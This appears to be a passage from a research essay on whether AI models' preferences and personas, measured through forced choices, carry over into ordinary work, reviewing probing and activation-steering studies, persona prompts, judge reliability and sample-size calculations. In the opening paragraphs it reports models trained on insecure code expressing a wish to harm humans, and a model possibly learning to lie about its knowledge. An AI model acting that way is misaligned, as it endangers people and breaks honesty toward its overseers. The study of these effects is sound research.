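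The best evidence against the rival view is that training a model on one kind of task can change its behaviour on another. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm humans. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. In the first experiment, training on coding work changed what the models said about themselves, which is the reverse of a persona seen in forced choices carrying over into ordinary work. A change of character would produce this effect, but separate habits for code and conversation would not.

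In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader objected that the theory would have fit equally well if models trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, since most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. One of the authors replied that the training examples looked deliberately bad. The reader disputed this but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection is a good reason to give more weight to predictions that the theory's supporters make before seeing the results.

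*The Persona Selection Model* doesn't claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts. Training leaves the model with a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation influences which one appears. The paper also leaves open whether the Assistant explains all of a model's behaviour. For example, post-training might create a mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020.

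A model could likewise answer preference questions as one character and write reports as another. The theory is hard to test by comparing outputs because it allows a persona seen in forced choices either to carry over into ordinary work or to appear only in the choices.

Marks and colleagues found that a preference affected what a model wrote even when nobody had asked it to choose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and stopped the message at "it came up". Heads meant a dice probability calculation, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. It favoured the preferred outcome across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

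The message belonged to the user, so the preference affected text outside the Assistant's own replies. The Assistant's traits may influence everything the model generates, or the model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The test still differs from ordinary work, though, because the model had to supply only one word. In the printed example, the preference is also an aversion to serious harm, a trait that developers take particular care to train.

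### Probes and steering

While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 3 27B, the list has 5,376 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. To use $\hat{\mu}$ to estimate how much a model favours a task, researchers choose weights that work well for some tasks and then test the formula on others. Accurate estimates on those other tasks show that the activations contain information about the preference.

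They don't show that the model uses this information. A thermometer predicts whether people will take off their coats, but moving its needle won't change what anyone wears. Steering is like moving the needle, in that researchers add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant. The probe's estimate is 5. Adding half of each weight changes the activations to 4 and 0.5, and the estimate rises to 7.5. Researchers call $w$ a direction because it specifies how far to move each activation relative to the others. If moving the activations in this direction changes what the model does, the activations had some influence on its behaviour.

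### A direction that controls choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours a task. They had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 6,000, including real chatbot requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, and used the choices to fit a utility for each task. They trained a probe to predict these utilities from Gemma's activations at the end of a prompt containing one task and no choice. The probe's estimates correlated at .87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at .83 for tasks on topics left out of the training.

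Such a probe might only detect features that popular tasks have in common. To check this, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, changes in the probe's estimates for related tasks had a correlation of .95 with changes in the model's choices. In a finer test, the researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from an interest in a subject to a dislike of it. Of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject showed the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons.

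The direction also doesn't seem to be just a harm detector. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the probe without the main set of harmful requests, they got almost the same direction.

To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma 150 pairs of tasks. They added the direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, by up to 6 percent of the activations' typical size. Without steering, Gemma would choose a task half the time on average, because the researchers steered each pair both ways. Gemma chose a task about 1 percent of the time under the strongest steering against it and about 99 percent of the time under the strongest steering in its favour. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers settled on 6 percent after seeing the results, but that can hardly account for so large a difference.

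The same direction worked when prompts gave Gemma other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. Across six personas, steering moved the choice from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on average. Steering could make the evil character choose helpful tasks, so it doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that steering might instead make one task more noticeable. That would matter for carry-over, because when a user asks for one report, there is no second task for it to stand out from.

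Some of the internal activity behind the model's choices is specific to choosing. In another test, the researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. The model reversed its choice about 84 percent of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still reversed about 31 percent of the time. The copied activations must therefore have included something like "pick the second option", which would not help the model write a report.

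When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98 to 99 percent of the model's choices stayed the same. The direction is enough to change a choice, but the model can choose without it, probably because the information is spread over many directions.

The steering also failed in a second, larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Its probe predicted utilities even better than Gemma's did, but a push of 5 percent moved the choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times as strong moved them by only 5 to 17 points, with no steady trend. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, but it illustrates why a probe's accuracy isn't evidence that the signal it reads causes the choices.

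### Steering longer replies

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma along the direction while it answered open-ended questions, such as what makes a meaningful life. They report that this appears to amplify the active persona, making the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. If so, the direction influences open-ended answers as well as choices between two tasks.

The evidence from replies is much weaker than the evidence from choices. A judge who didn't know how the replies had been steered rated how evil the evil character's replies were. On questions about the character itself, the average rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9 with a push of 3 percent. The default Assistant's ratings stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, whatever the push, so the direction doesn't simply represent evil. The researchers ran this scoring only for the evil persona, and the evidence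 for the contrarian one consists of sample replies. The choice result, by contrast, is a count of which task the model did, and it held under every persona tested.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. In a printed example, the unsteered model stepped out of the evil role and praised empathy, while the steered model stayed in the role and praised betrayal. Steering may have made the model more willing to play the part without changing how the character's preferences affected the model's answers. A question about the meaning of life also invites a character to express itself, whereas a request for a sales report does not.

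A further experiment came closer to ordinary work. Gilg and colleagues wrote nine long business requests that each contained an ethical problem, such as an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote a harmless version of each, with the problem replaced by another passage. Without any change to its activations, Gemma never raised an ethical concern about the harmless versions. When the researchers pushed the activations for the replacement passage in the unfavourable direction, Gemma raised a concern 49 percent of the time. When they did the same for a neutral passage of similar length, it raised one 2 percent of the time.

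A direction learned from choices between tasks can change the content of a reply to a work request, at least in Gemma. This is the strongest internal evidence for a link between forced choices and ordinary work. But the change concerned ethics, where developers train both choices and replies, and researchers produced it by intervening in the model. It doesn't show that Gemma's ordinary preference for one task over another affects what it writes.

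### Personality directions in a questionnaire and in stories

Frising and Balcells (2025) found a sharper contrast between choices and writing in their study of personality traits, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then prompted the model with the characters' self-descriptions, recorded its activations, and found the direction in those activations that best predicted the characters' questionnaire scores for each trait.

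To test the direction for extraversion, the researchers asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten. Half were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and half were introverted. As the researchers pushed the model harder along the direction, it shifted step by step from choosing introverted statements to choosing extraverted ones. Not every method of finding a direction worked. The test also resembled the source material, since five of the ten statements came from the original questionnaire.

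Frising and Balcells then used steering on open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a difficult decision or reply to an unhappy customer. They read the replies and concluded that steering had minimal effect, but they used no scores or judge, so they could have missed a modest effect. For the prompt about a decision, they printed one reply at each of five steering strengths. The stories differ. In one, the narrator calms an angry friend, and in another, a musician considers a steady job. One reply per strength is too few to tell whether steering or chance caused the differences.

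The researchers suggest several explanations besides a failure of steering:

- Personality may show only subtly in answers about hypothetical situations.
- The context, such as customer support, may override the trait. When they added a description of an extravert to the prompt of the questionnaire test, steering no longer had any visible effect there either.
- A Big Five trait combines many different tendencies, so a direction averaged over all of them may not correspond to anything the model uses when it writes.
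- The model may represent a trait by several directions together, or in a way that no straight direction can capture.

Their examples of prompted personas somewhat support the explanation from context. A smaller Llama model prompted with descriptions of Tony Soprano grumbled when asked to name the primary colours, but it remained polite to an unhappy customer even when the prompt described Soprano as insulting people. Since even a strong prompt had little effect on the reply to the customer, a weak steering effect there would be little evidence about whether the trait can influence writing.

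Frising and Balcells also propose that written instructions generally dominate steering. Gilg and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because their steering overcame detailed persona prompts. The studies differ in the model, the kind of steering direction and where they applied it, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### What a shared representation would establish

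If steering a model along one direction in its activations changed both its choices and the quality of its reports, this would show that a preference could affect the reports, but not that it ordinarily does. Steering can change activations more than a real difference in preference would, so it can reveal a connection that has almost no influence in normal use.

It also would not show that one character is responsible for both. The probe trained on the choices of Gemma's default persona also predicted the evil persona's choices, with a correlation of .24, although the two personas' utilities correlated at −.15. That prediction is weak, but it suggests that characters with opposed tastes partly share a way of representing what they favour. The sharing may have limits, because a similar probe for Qwen failed almost completely on a version of the model fine-tuned to be sadistic.

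Other directions could help identify the character a model is playing. *The Assistant Axis* describes one that tracks how strongly a model is in its default Assistant mode. Researchers could measure it while a model answers preference questions and again while it writes a report. A large difference would suggest that the answers and the report come from different characters, which would be a reason to doubt that the answers predict how the model behaves when writing the report.

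The essay contest could be used to test directly whether a preference affects the quality of the model's writing. Researchers could use a probe on the sentence about the prize to check that the model represents 60 pandas as better than one cockroach while writing. They could then steer that sentence along the probe's direction, with a random direction as a control, and have judges compare the essays. If small pushes improved the essays, the preference would be able to affect effort, and the original prizes were probably too weak to produce that effect. If even a push large enough to reverse the model's choices left the essays unchanged, while an instruction to try harder still improved them, the direction would seem to affect what the model chooses but not how hard it works.

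## How task design decides what can be detected

Two researchers testing the same persona in the same model could reach opposite conclusions because one asked for book reviews and the other for unit conversions. Their conclusions also depend on how directly the request calls for the trait, what else shapes the text, how many texts they compare and how they score them.

### Room for the trait

The same internal steering can change one kind of answer a lot and another hardly at all. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three open models towards seven traits, including humour, optimism and evil, and towards their opposites, while the models answered ten school exam questions. Some were factual science questions, such as how substances cross a cell membrane, and others asked for an interpretation of a text. GPT-5.2 marked the answers from 0 to 1 using the exam's rubric.

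The table shows how much the marks changed on average, in either direction, when the researchers steered two of the models towards the traits.

| Model | Interpretive questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.261 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.105 | 0.010 |

Someone who tested the larger model only on science would conclude that these traits hardly affect its answers. Wu and Henriksson suggest that interpretive questions leave more freedom to choose evidence and build an argument. An answer about cell membranes can be gloomy or facetious and still contain the facts that earn the marks.

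But the marks measure quality, not humour or optimism. In the smaller model, steering towards the opposite traits also lowered the marks, even when the opposite was "factual" or "serious". The bad answers contained invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes. The researchers conclude that steering often disrupts a model instead of adjusting its style. Interpretive answers may simply be easier to spoil. To show that they allow more humour, someone would have to score how funny they are.

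Across all questions, steering towards the traits changed the smaller model's marks by an average of 0.172 and the larger model's by 0.021, and none of the larger model's effects was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that larger models resist personas. The researchers multiplied every model's steering vectors by the same number without rescaling them, so the steering may have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations. The larger model's average is also lower than its figures in the table suggest, probably because rises and falls on different questions partly cancelled out.

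Conversations differ in the same way. Han, Kwon and Gratch (*Personality Expression Across Contexts*, 2026) gave models short prompts that set one Big Five trait high or low. The models then made small talk, argued over a refund, agreed on which artworks to save from a fire, or comforted someone. A classifier given only the wording separated high from low most clearly in the small talk, and less clearly in the refund dispute and the discussion of artworks. An LLM judge given the context found clear differences in the discussion of artworks too. A task can therefore seem to leave little room for a trait only because the measure doesn't detect how the trait appears there.

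### Questions that invite the trait

Researchers can also vary how directly a question calls for a trait. Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, turned each person's online posts into a list of numbers that, when placed before a prompt, made a small Qwen model write more like that person. They then asked the model two sets of questions. Eight neutral questions described everyday situations, such as a plan being cancelled at the last minute. Twelve interview questions each targeted a trait without naming it, for example by asking how someone behaves when they arrive at a party where they know almost no one.

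A classifier trained on human posts predicted each person's Myers-Briggs type from the model's answers. Each score below is the probability that the classifier ranks a random person with a given preference above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The quick persona comes from a single estimate, and the refined persona from further fitting to the person's posts. LUAR, RoBERTa and MiniLM are ways of turning text into numbers for the classifier.

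| Text encoder | Quick persona, neutral | Quick persona, interview | Refined persona, neutral | Refined persona, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | .649 | .729 | .754 | .782 |
| RoBERTa | .597 | .611 | .686 | .686 |
| MiniLM | .638 | .724 | .792 | .790 |

Interview questions helped with the quick persona in every row, but with the refined persona only in the first. This suggests that the type of question matters most when the persona is faint, and a preference that nobody trained or prompted is likely to be faint. The evidence is thin, though, because the scores come from 120 people, the interview also gave the classifier twelve answers instead of eight, and one rival method's score fell from .661 to .632 in the interview.

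Interview questions are also limited because they resemble questionnaire items. A question about a party tests whether a persona appears when the model is asked about the relevant trait. To find out whether the persona appears without being asked about, researchers need tasks that the trait could affect but that don't mention it, such as planning the party.

### Signals stronger than the persona

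A persona has to stand out against everything else that shapes a text, including the underlying model's habits. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) measured both influences in *Reach Into The CHOIR*. They gave nine models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for metaphors about time, and asked for 25 ranked responses to each. The models answered as five invented characters with long profiles. The researchers then grouped similar responses into concepts and used the concepts to try to identify which model and character had produced each set of lists.

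They identified the model 87.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 11 percent. Identifying the character was much harder. Even when they looked at one model at a time, they were right in 32.3 percent of cases, against 20 percent by chance. That figure stayed between 28 and 32 percent after they removed concepts that resembled the profiles' wording, so the signal did not come only from that wording.

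When the researchers classified all nine models' lists together, they identified the character only 10.1 percent of the time. That is worse than guessing, but the same method scored just 2.4 percent with shuffled character labels, so the lists still held some trace of the characters. Differences between models had obscured most of the differences between characters. An experiment that compared a cautious persona in one company's model with a daring persona in another's would therefore mostly measure differences between the two models.

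The characters mattered most on wide prompts, those with many possible answers. On the 13 widest prompts, giving different models the same character raised a measure of their agreement from 0.031 to 0.110. On the 24 narrowest, agreement fell from 0.239 to 0.223. Part of this pattern follows from how Wigler and Tsfasman defined width. They counted low agreement without a character as a sign of a wide prompt, and prompts picked for an unusually low score tend to score higher the next time, with or without a character.

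### How often the occasion arises

A task cannot reveal even a strong trait if it gives the model no chance to show it. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025. A language model sorted them by whether Claude's replies were mainly factual or required significant interpretation, and human reviewers judged 94 percent of a sample of these decisions correct. The model found that 44.0 percent of the conversations required significant interpretation.

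The share that required a value judgement was probably lower. Inventing a band name takes interpretation but rarely requires weighing honesty against kindness. However, values can also affect which facts a reply includes, and the filter would miss that.

Within the 44 percent, the researchers found some value in nearly every conversation, but the most common were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which almost any assistant would show. More distinctive values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up disproportionately in relationship advice. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values they identified appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. A random sample of 1,000 such conversations would probably contain no example of a value that rare, even if the model held it firmly. To test whether a particular trait carries over, researchers should therefore choose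 tasks that call for it rather than sample requests at random.

### Sample size and dilution

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for how many questions an experiment needs. When judges pick the better of two texts, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2} = \frac{1.96}{d^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the distance between the true win rate and one half, so a win rate of 60 percent gives a $d$ of 0.1. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a verdict that is equally likely to go either way. The figures below are original calculations from this formula, not results that Miller or the other researchers report.

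| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50 percent quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it, so including irrelevant tasks greatly increases that number. Suppose a trait produces a win rate of 60 percent on one task in ten and has no effect on the others. The average win rate is then 51 percent, and an experiment that mixes all the tasks needs about 19,600 pairs, while one that uses only the relevant tasks needs 196. In general, if a share $s$ of the tasks is relevant, mixing them with the others multiplies the number of pairs by $1/s^2$.

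Researchers who already have a mixed sample can recover some of this loss by labelling the tasks as relevant or irrelevant before looking at the results. About 1,960 random pairs would contain the 196 relevant pairs they need.

Testing many combinations makes differences even harder to detect, because each test then needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms rare. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) studied language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. With 100 cases, it could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations in a single comparison. After correction for the 666 possible comparisons among 37 models, the smallest detectable difference rose to 0.48.

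The same reasoning shows how large an effect the essay contest in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* could have missed. Each of its 28 combinations of model and task had 300 pairs, and correcting for 28 tests replaces the 1.96 in the brackets with about 3.12. Solving for $d$ gives 0.114, so a combination needed a true win rate of about 61 percent to have an 80 percent chance of passing. Removing ties leaves an average of 138 pairs per combination, which raises the required win rate to about 67 percent. No combination was positive, but several could still have had modest effects.

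The pooled result is more informative. Its 95 percent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so the whole experiment would usually have detected an average win rate of about 53.5 percent. Dilution is also less of a concern here than for most traits, because a prize could make a model try harder on any writing task. But if the prizes had raised the win rate to 60 percent in a quarter of the pairs and had no effect in the rest, the average would have been 52.5 percent, and the experiment would have missed the effect about half the time.

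All these calculations assume the pairs are independent. If the researchers reuse a few essay topics, an oddity of one topic can affect many pairs. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the margin of error on one reading test about three times as large, equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the data. The effect is probably smaller when both texts in a pair share a topic, but adding new topics is still safer than adding more essays on the old ones.

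### Faulty instruments

Even a large experiment can miss an effect if it measures the wrong thing. In the essay contest, Zhou and Ackerman told the judges to consider only clarity, coherence, specificity and strength of argument. Those criteria suited a test of effort. But if the promise of saving pandas had filled the essays with examples about animals, a judge who followed the instructions would have ignored that change.

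*PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether LLM judges can tell from a dialogue which character is speaking, and concluded that they aren't yet good enough to judge role-play. Extra training on role-play data didn't help, but stronger reasoning did. Researchers can check LLM judges against people, but the check is often small. For *Persistent Personas?* (2025), one of the researchers scored 250 items by hand. Agreement with the LLM judge was fair in most areas and lower for the quality of answers to general instructions, where several answers could be equally good. Those tasks also leave the most room for a persona to show.

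The judge model's own character can also affect the scores. When Wu and Henriksson steered judge models towards evil or rudeness, the models generally marked more harshly, and when they steered them towards goodness or optimism, the models generally marked more leniently. The marks shifted 2.5 to 3 times as much on English questions as on science questions. Having the judge compare two texts reduces this problem, because a harsh judge marks both texts harshly.

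Classifiers can fail on kinds of text that weren't in their training data, which may be one reason personas were recognised less often in agents' emails than in chat replies. Cho and Cheong applied classifiers trained on human posts to a model's answers. With the refined persona, the same answers to the neutral questions scored .686 with one encoder and .792 with another, so the choice of encoder mattered more than the type of question. They also built the personas with LUAR, a writing-style encoder, so a classifier that uses LUAR may give copied style a high score. They added the other two encoders to check for this.

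Improvements are hard to detect when scores are already near the maximum, which may have hidden an improvement by GPT-5.5 in the programming experiment with the librarian persona. By the same kind of calculation as before, detecting a persona that removes a third of the errors takes about 3,800 independent tests per version if the pass rate starts at 97 percent, but only about 130 if it starts at 50 percent. Using harder tasks is therefore much more efficient than adding more tasks.

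Finally, the wording of a prompt can produce the answer that researchers hope to find. Wigler and Tsfasman asked models to describe themselves, using two versions of the question. In the answers, 78.3 percent of the concepts closely matched the question's wording when it contained suggestive vocabulary about experience and function, compared with 4.4 percent when it didn't. This shows that models borrow words from a question, but not that they recognise a test and play along. Borrowing alone could still make a persona seem to carry over into ordinary work, for instance if a task prompt mentions risk and the researchers then count remarks about risk.

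### A design that separates the explanations

When a persona shows in a model's choices but not in its work, the persona may not influence the work, the work may give the model too little opportunity to express it, or the measurement may miss it. Testing the same persona in several formats within one experiment could distinguish these explanations.

The researchers would train cautious, daring and neutral versions of one model by the same procedure. Caution is a convenient trait because it could affect content (whether a plan includes insurance), style (how often the text hedges) and effort (whether the model checks the figures).

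They would then write 800 tasks. In half of them, a cautious person and a daring one should act differently, as when planning a mountain hike or writing a script that deletes old files. In the other half, such as converting a recipe to metric units, they shouldn't. People who don't know the results would do the sorting. Each task would come in three formats:

- As a choice, the model picks one of two hiking plans, with "It depends" available half the time.
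- In a chat, a user asks what to think about before the hike.
- As work, the model writes the full plan as a document for a walking club.

Every answer would come from a new session, so that an earlier choice couldn't act as an instruction when the model writes the document. No prompt would mention caution or risk.

For the positive control, the neutral version would repeat all the tasks with an instruction to be as cautious as possible. A second, milder instruction, such as telling the model it is a fairly careful planner, would show whether the measures can also detect a faint trait. Without the milder control, the experiment requires 9,600 outputs, fewer than the 16,800 texts in the main comparison of the essay contest.

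LLM judges would compare the cautious and daring versions' texts without knowing which version wrote which, and score three things separately. For content, another model would reduce each text to a plain list of recommendations, and the judges would pick the more cautious list. For style, they would see only passages in which both texts recommend the same thing. For effort, the researchers would plant a mistake in each brief, such as a wrong total, and count how often the model corrected it. They would also tell each version to look for mistakes, because a version that still missed them would be unable to find them rather than careless. People would score a sample of the same texts to check the judges' scores.

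Detecting a win rate of 60 percent requires about 262 decisive pairs after correcting for three measures of the work. The 400 relevant tasks would provide that many even if a third of the comparisons ended in ties. The table shows how to interpret the main patterns on those tasks.

| Where the cautious and daring versions differ | Positive control in the work format | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
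| Choices, chat and work | Detected | The trait carries over |
| Choices and chat | Detected | Something about the work format suppresses the trait |
| Choices only | Detected | The trait has little or no influence outside choices |
| Choices only | Not detected, and readers see no difference | The work leaves too little room |
| Choices only | Not detected, but readers see a clear difference | The measurement misses the trait |

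The irrelevant tasks, such as converting recipes, would guard against a false positive. If the cautious version also seemed more cautious on these tasks, the judges might be reacting to some other difference, or the training might have changed the model's manner in general. Comparing both versions with the neutral one would show which of them had changed.

To test for a preference that nobody trained, the researchers could reuse the formats, controls and separate scores, but keep the same model and vary who benefits, as with the quarterly reports for a poetry press and an accountancy firm. They would need many presses and many firms, because any two clients differ in more than how much the model likes them.
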